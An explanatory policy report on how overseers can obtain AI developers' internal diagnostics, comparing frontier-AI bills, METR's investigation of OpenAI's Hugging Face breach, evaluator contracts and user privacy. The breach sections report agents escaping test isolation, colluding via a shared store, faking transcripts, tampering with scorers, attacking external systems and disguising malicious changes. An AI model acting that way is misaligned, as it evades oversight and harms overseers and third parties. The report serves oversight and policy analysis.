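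Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a frontier-model safety bill, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors of the later federal bill treat the Illinois bill as closely similar to the California and New York laws.

California legislators have also considered two bills about the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would take complaints about their conduct. Bills like these could make auditors more trustworthy, but they don't by themselves oblige developers to show auditors anything, so an auditor without access to a system's internal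 diagnostics would still have to rely on what the developer said about them.

### What a federal regulator would see

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) deals directly with access. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and set tiers for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. To count as "large", a developer would also need to have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

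Every developer in these tiers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. The definition includes any loss of control, even if it causes no death or injury, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. Large developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These FRONTIER Act requirements resemble those in SB 53, but they are somewhat broader and require faster reporting.

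Section 4(c) adds an annual audit for large developers. The auditor gets timely access to all the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor from keeping or removing anything, and require the work to be done on its premises. In the example, an auditor might read all 200 flagged replies on a company laptop and then have to write its report from memory.

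The audit is also fairly narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. If the framework doesn't cover deception probes, the developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need their results. This gives developers some reason to keep their frameworks vague, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the contents.

The FRONTIER Act is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary receives an unredacted audit report. Under section 4(c), the developer sends the Under Secretary a redacted copy, and it need only provide a redacted version even if the Under Secretary asks for the report. But section 4(f) requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, and the audit report is one of the documents it has to publish.

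A developer that wanted to keep its redactions could argue that the specific rule for audit reports overrides the general one. It could add that the drafters explicitly granted full access in section 5, and would have done the same for audit reports if they had intended it.

Both rules probably apply, since the developer can obey both by sending two copies. Section 4(c) would still serve a purpose, because the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in would get the audit report only through that provision, and only in redacted form. The inconsistency may just be a drafting error, since the bill also repeatedly refers to lettered subsections of section 2, which contains only numbered paragraphs. The Under Secretary could probably settle the matter with a regulation on redactions, which section 3 allows, but having Congress fix the text would be much safer.

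On this reading, the Under Secretary sees the whole audit report, but not necessarily the evidence behind it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. A report that said "We examined the results of internal tests for deception" might meet that requirement without mentioning the 200 flags. Section 4 gives the Under Secretary no right to the auditor's working papers, which may not exist if the auditor could not take notes.

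Section 5 would require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. The organisation would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer could impose confidentiality rules on the organisation, but they would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the organisation would have to report any material limits on its access.

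Section 5 also lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see the unredacted assessment and its "supporting materials" on request. Both the developer and the verification organisation must keep these for five years, so the government would still have something to request even if taking copies away were banned. If the organisation had relied on the probe, officials could ask for all 10,000 scores, and the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce the result. However, the FRONTIER Act does not define "supporting materials", so a developer might dispute whether the term covers measurements that the organisation saw but did not use.

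The bill exempts section 5 material from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records, but not the material that developers send under section 4, including incident reports, internal-use summaries and unredacted copies. The Under Secretary must restrict incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff who need them, but this doesn't exempt them from FOIA. To withhold section 4 material, officials would have to rely on FOIA's general exemption for confidential commercial information, which would probably protect a description of the probe but might not protect the bare facts of an incident.

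Even the section 5 exemption may be defective. Since 2009, FOIA has required new statutes that create this kind of exemption to cite section 552(b)(3) of title 5. The FRONTIER Act cites only section 552. A court might overlook the omission because the intention is so clear, but a developer handing over its most sensitive measurements would not want to depend on that.

### The laws compared

The American laws in force require developers to report their conclusions and describe incidents. Only the EU Act and the top tier of the FRONTIER Act give a regulator a clear way to obtain the underlying measurements.

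| Law | Who is covered | What triggers a report | What the developer or auditor sends, and to whom | Secrecy | Maximum penalty | Can the regulator demand raw internal measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Release, a serious incident or a Commission request | Model Reports, incident reports and answers, to the AI Office | Article 78 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably yes, if strictly necessary |
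| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Internal-use assessments, usually every three months; incidents within 15 days | Summaries and incident reports, to the Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the state's public-records law | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Incidents within 72 hours | Incident reports, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers may redact what they publish | $1 million, then $3 million | Not through incident reports |
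| FRONTIER Act, section 4 (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations; audits and summaries only for large ones | Incidents within 72 hours, summaries every three months, audits every year | Incident reports, summaries and audit reports, to the Under Secretary | Staff access limits for incident reports and summaries; no express FOIA exemption | $1 million per violation per day | Probably not, though the auditor may see them |
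| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | Very large developers | Assessments at least every six months | Verification reports, to the Under Secretary | Express FOIA exemption, perhaps defective | $1 million per violation per day | Yes, if they support an assessment |

Because the bill's penalty accrues daily, a very large developer that denied its verification organisation access for 90 days could owe $90 million. By contrast, the penalty for a single failure to send California a summary is at most $1 million, however long the failure lasts, unless a court treats it as several violations. The bill's daily penalty does not apply to the duty to show supporting materials to the government, but the Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

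### Should federal law replace state duties?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute this pre-emption clause targets. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, laws that protect minors, and laws that regulate businesses that use AI.

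Supporters of the federal bill want a single set of national rules. Obernolte told the Ripon Advance, in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". Without it, a company may soon have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Separate reports cost money and can distract the engineers trying to contain the incident. Each extra office that holds a sensitive report is also another place it could leak from.

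Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the trade group's chief economist that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislators enacted 131 in 2025, so it is almost no use for estimating the value of replacing three statutes on frontier safety.

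The leak argument also has a problem, because the FRONTIER Act lets every state attorney general opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries. That could put copies in 50 state offices, and the bill doesn't exempt those copies from state public-records laws. SB 53 already offers a way to address duplicate paperwork without pre-emption. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least equivalent to the state's, and a developer that complies with the federal rule then satisfies California's.

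Critics fear that states would give up working laws for weaker or untested ones. An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because its pre-emption was so broad. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the pre-emption to get state measures struck down in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

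The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause is narrower, and some of the Act's duties are stricter than California's, so the worry about weaker rules applies less to it. But the bill sets no delay for pre-emption, which would presumably begin on enactment. Large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a framework or commission an audit, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. For several months, California might be unable to enforce its reporting rules while the federal ones were not yet working. Congress could avoid this by delaying pre-emption until the federal duties begin.

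A court might also take the word "new" to mean obligations that states impose after the bill passes, which would leave SB 53 in force. The July summary clearly doesn't intend that reading, but both sides could litigate it, and developers would be unsure where to send their reports in the meantime.

Another objection, raised in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, is that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that employees, like any member of the public, could use the incident channel, but that the bill would not protect their jobs afterwards. This matters for internal diagnostics because an engineer may be the only person able to tell an overseer that the company left the 200 flags out of its summary.

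California law might partly fill this gap. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell a federal authority about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The pre-emption clause covers developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports but does not mention employees' reports, so this protection would probably survive, though only for a limited group of staff in one state.

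Congress has not passed the bill. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Broadband Breakfast reported that the text had not appeared by 29 November.

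Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, according to the election results in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but calls the timing uncertain because the president is still a Republican.

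The executive branch has also opposed state AI laws. In a February 2026 letter, the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable". The bill, which would have required incident reports within 15 days, later did not pass the state Senate. The President has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can pre-empt state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Until a court or Congress settles the matter, developers should assume that the state duties apply.

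Trahan's revised version would replace the original clause with "floor" pre-emption, which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. This answers the states' main objection, and Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a federal ceiling. But floor pre-emption would give up much of the uniformity the industry wanted, since developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

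Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Incident deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but secrecy rules are much harder. If a state required developers to publish their audit reports without redactions, the public would learn more about the risks, but so would anyone who wanted to steal a model or get around its safeguards. The state and the developer could each claim that their position was more protective, so the revised bill would need to define "more protective" to prevent that dispute.

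## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see by agreement

While legislators debate disclosure duties, AI developers have given a few outsiders access by contract. Investigators working under one of these contracts wrote the most detailed public account of the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could cut text from their report before publication. A legal duty to disclose would add little if access on such terms gives overseers what they need.

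Earlier terms were more restrictive. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early and final versions of its o3 model and that it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". METR (2026) could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought when it evaluated the model in June, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

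The best evidence of voluntary access before the breach is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

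### How the breach happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) outlines the incident. During internal security tests in July, the company's models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the models did this and, as far as anyone can tell, why.

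The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The test's designers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and each was supposed to work alone.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They could install software from a shared store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started leaving messages in the store. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

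Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions, and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test never ran that check, but the agents tried to beat it by faking the transcripts, replacing the target programs and tampering with the scoring. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which METR thinks was mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

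These findings bear on whether California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the breach, which may depend on whether the agents deceived the company. METR found that agents had faked the recorded output of a command in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. The strongest known examples of agents hiding their actions from people, such as labeling a malicious code change "isolated diagnostics", involved Hugging Face and other targets. A lawyer could still argue that an agent that tries to fool OpenAI's scorer is trying to deceive OpenAI. Nobody outside the company could have debated this without the transcripts.

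### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

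The team did not examine three items on the list METR had published of what such an investigation should cover: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them were also out of scope. The team could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

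OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks the later break-in is probably more informative about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, he says the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts".

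The first plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the evidence improved each time:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000; all 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million | A better picture, but most of the agents' activity was missing |
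| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

The team found the gap in the transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board, picking out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looking for the agents that had written them. Only 3 of the 15 agents appeared in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the team back to see a fuller set.

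Because transcripts were missing, the investigators thought until the third visit that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the message board, was a stage in some project. It was actually the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers of the cheating.

METR had no legal power to demand any of this. On 3 August it proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with what the team already had because collecting more would take too long. OpenAI reversed that decision after METR wrote in its next draft that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the attack. The prospect of publishing that sentence may have been METR's strongest leverage, and it only works on a company that cares what the report says.

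The full set was too much for the team to read in six days, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the humans took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but isn't confident it would have caught any. A legal right of access wouldn't solve these problems, though it could give investigators more time to check the agents' work.

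### What OpenAI cut, and what the investigators held back

Under the agreement, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work in general, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI removed some background on how the main research model was trained and used, and some figures, including details of transcript length. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR paraphrased many of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

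That assurance is valuable because readers can at least see where information is missing. But the missing explanation of how the model was trained is a major omission, because an overseer who wants to know whether the next model will do the same thing would start there.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The investigators also admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims.

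They were unusually honest to say so, and the published report is unflattering to OpenAI. Still, readers cannot tell which judgment calls the footnote refers to. The pressure was presumably towards a milder report, so its criticisms are probably more reliable than its reassurances.

### Pledges and bargaining in the autumn

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them the same employee-level access Anthropic had pledged. Late that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but gives no instructions for carrying it out.

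The evaluators published a letter asking, at a minimum, for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton.

The companies wanted more control in private than their pledges implied. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position, at least with some evaluators.

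Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports until the two sides know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind AI labs already use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause leaves the evaluator less independence if the company defines "confidential" broadly.

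Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who sees how a lab trains its best model can't forget it and may soon work for a rival. The information most valuable to a competitor is often also what an evaluator needs to judge the risk, so no simple rule separates the two. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also guard their intellectual property.

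One proposal in the talks was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would have serious drawbacks. METR could compare four companies in its May report because it worked with all of them, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations in partnership with OpenAI in June and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. So few organisations can do this work that exclusivity might leave some labs without a good evaluator. A waiting period before an evaluator moves to a competitor would have smaller drawbacks, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on such "cool off periods".

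Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on the talks, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, it could keep the right to approve Faculty's reports, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "without editorial control". CNA has reported that Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access.

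### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether that was justified.

The researchers' own statements focus on the access OpenAI was offering. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access the week he left. He says he asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

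Both accounts could be true, with the researchers breaking a confidentiality rule while the company backed away from its pledge. Either way, an engineer who wants to explain a worrying measurement to an outside evaluator now has good reason to consult a lawyer first. METR relied on such people during its visits, speaking in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

### Who decides what under the November agreements

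On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, evaluators can receive source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the evaluation. METR had much less access in June. But the company has a say in almost every choice and, Mother Jones reports, often approves each member of the evaluator's team.

The table gives the main terms. Where an agreement has no special rule on redaction, the table shows the standard practice that OpenAI described to Reuters.

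| Evaluator | What it examines | Who sets the scope | Which staff it can talk to | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Both sides agree it; OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons | Staff OpenAI selects; Apollo can ask for others | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
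| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Both sides agree on the run and the access; METR sets priorities within them | Part of the agreed access | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Both sides agree it; OpenAI approves the models and documents | Researchers OpenAI approves | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
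| Goodfire | The insides of models during training | Both sides agree it, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire publishes what it learns; OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI and test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions, but it may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

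Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI ignored 200 warnings from a deception probe. If Apollo finds the warnings in the monitoring records, it can report them, subject to redaction. If it can't find them and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule is a sensible guard against gossip, but it also lets OpenAI block the evidence that is hardest to find any other way.

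An employee who isn't on the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx on this rule and on the four evaluators' lack of access to the company's internal Slack messages. She says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

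METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour in October, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Transluce has only six weeks, though it and OpenAI plan a longer follow-up study in early 2027.

thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would check exactly that, so the bill and the contracts would give overseers quite different things.

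### How far this falls short of a full audit

In January 2026, researchers proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that helps classify these arrangements. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking that would still work if someone tried to deceive the auditor. The scale is for audits that verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

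METR's six days of work rank at or below the bottom of this scale because they covered one incident and excluded OpenAI's safeguards. Apollo's work is closer to a real AAL-1 audit because it will test specific safety claims over four months. But neither Apollo nor the other three evaluators will judge the company's practices against a standard. All four are doing a first phase of work with a limited scope, which falls far short of continuous checking.

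When METR searched for missing authors in August, it tested for itself whether the data was complete, which is a small example of what the higher levels require. But it could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems, and it had to trust the company's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign that they weren't. An auditor at AAL-4 would need to fetch the records itself or have technical proof that nobody had altered them.

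### Does access by contract make a duty unnecessary?

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that it has expanded quickly, while Congress has still not passed the FRONTIER Act. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for a post about a model evaluation. By August, METR had read, with a lot of help from AI, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the company's worst known incident. By November, OpenAI was offering evaluators source code and training data.

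The parties to a contract can also adapt to problems that no legislator would foresee. OpenAI switched off its safety filters when they blocked METR's analysis, and raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute when the analysis ran too slowly. Its researchers also took time in a very busy month to explain how they had assembled the data, whereas staff who expect a fine may answer a regulator's questions through lawyers.

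This argument's weakness is that OpenAI could have refused at every step. It refused to let METR look at the break-in to its own systems, and in November it agreed to less than METR wanted, even though the August investigation had gone well. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's footnote is direct evidence that she is right, and METR has more standing to resist than most organisations.

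Outsiders also learn nothing through voluntary access about companies that invite no one. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, believes the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented but says he can't be sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. He overstates this a little, since California's law requires some incidents to be reported, but the breach may well have fallen outside that law's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's openness was also partly a response to political pressure after the breach, and that pressure might not last through a year without a major incident.

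A law could keep most of the flexibility of these agreements. It could require that someone other than the developer choose the investigators, the dates and the questions after a serious incident, and it could bar developers from excluding an evaluator for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. The developer and the investigators could still agree on desks, computing limits and which documents stay in the building. The developer could protect its secrets by letting investigators read the logs only on its premises, as OpenAI did in August.

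Such a law might reduce goodwill, and legislators would have to protect employees who speak to investigators. But the law would have let METR ask about the message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems without worrying about being invited back.

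## Privacy of users and of the AI system itself

The transcripts METR read at OpenAI came from agents working through a test without customers. Other internal diagnostics come from real conversations, in which people describe their illnesses, debts and marriages. A duty to disclose these diagnostics could let strangers read those conversations. Some philosophers also ask whether an AI system could one day have a claim to privacy. Users already have a serious claim, but overseers can satisfy most of it if they accept some loss of evidence. The system's claim is very weak today, and even a strong version would be a stronger objection to measuring the system than to telling an overseer the results.

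### Why activations can give away the text

Suppose the 10,000 replies in the opening example went to customers. To find out what the deception probe missed, an overseer needs at least some of the 9,800 replies the probe did not flag, and nearly all of those went to customers whose conversations involved no lie. The developer might offer to withhold the text and send only the activations, which a person can't read.

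Disclosing a model's activations without users' prompts may protect users very little. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied the standard kind of language model, which reads text from left to right in tokens (words or pieces of words). They proved that two different prompts almost certainly produce different activations at the last token, so the activations identify the prompt.

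The proof compares the activations that two different prompts produce at their last token. The squared distance between these activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means it is very smooth. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in it. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is above zero, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Developers start training from random weights, and ordinary training steps can't move them into the small set. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two with the same activations.

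The researchers also recovered prompts from activations in practice. The activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can work through the text one token at a time. The attacker runs the model on candidates for the first token, keeps the one whose activations match, and moves on to the second. One of the models they tested, a compressed version of Llama with 8 billion weights, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A ten-token prompt therefore takes at most about 1.3 million attempts, although there are about 10^51 possible prompts of that length. The method recovered all 50 test prompts perfectly, in about nine minutes each on average.

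Real conversations are much longer. At the same speed, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on one chip, and 10,000 of them would take about 17 years. Reading everyone's conversations this way would be expensive, but reading one politician's would not. The attacker also has to be able to run the model. An overseer who receives only a file of activations can't do that, but an evaluator with white-box access can.

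To make a user's text harder to recover, the developer could send only the activations from the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues' method needs the activations at every position, as does the one in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on the small model GPT-2. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last position to future work. But someone who already suspects what a user wrote could run that text through the model and check whether the activations match. The developer could also add noise to the activations, but the method is guaranteed to work while the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. More noise than that might make the probe's readings unreliable.

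Word probabilities, which evaluators can get with grey-box access, carry a similar risk. A model computes them from its final activations, *h*. The logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, so enough of these ratios give as many equations as there are unknowns. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to recover *h* up to a linear transformation, which normally loses no information. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts also produce different word probabilities. Recovering a prompt's text from these probabilities is harder, and existing methods usually do so only approximately.

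Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that activations are "the prompt in disguise" and deserve the same legal protection as the text. They contrast this with the Hamburg data protection commissioner's view that a model's weights are not personal data. That view concerns traces of training data in the weights, so it doesn't settle whether activations computed from a user's message are personal data. The researchers' conclusion seems right for activations at every position. But a probe score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has only 101 possible values, so it can't encode a conversation.

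### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case against OpenAI shows how an American court weighed users' privacy against an outsider's need for evidence. The New York Times and other publishers allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2024 they asked OpenAI for logs of conversations related to their content. OpenAI keeps old logs compressed and said it could not search them without unpacking them, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample.

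In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says the publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. They picked the conversations from a list of metadata. OpenAI then unpacked them and ran a process to remove personally identifying information.

In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to run keyword searches and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

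*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains why the unrelated conversations mattered. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT harms the market for the articles. Even a conversation that copies nothing can help show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper. An overseer needs the unflagged replies for a similar reason.

Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found them adequately protected because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI had de-identified it, and a protective order covered it. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* describes that order as limiting what can be disclosed to external parties. The logs would therefore go to the publishers' side and not to the public, though OpenAI complained that other plaintiffs in the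 consolidated litigation had also asked to inspect all 20 million.

OpenAI relied on an earlier wiretap case, in which an appeals court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had no right to irrelevant recordings, even under a protective order. Stein distinguished the two cases because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, while the people on the recordings did not know anyone was listening.

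That difference is real but limited. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a divorce has chosen to tell OpenAI, but not a newspaper's lawyers. Some users object even to the reviewers OpenAI chooses. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two users allege that workers at other firms review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them.

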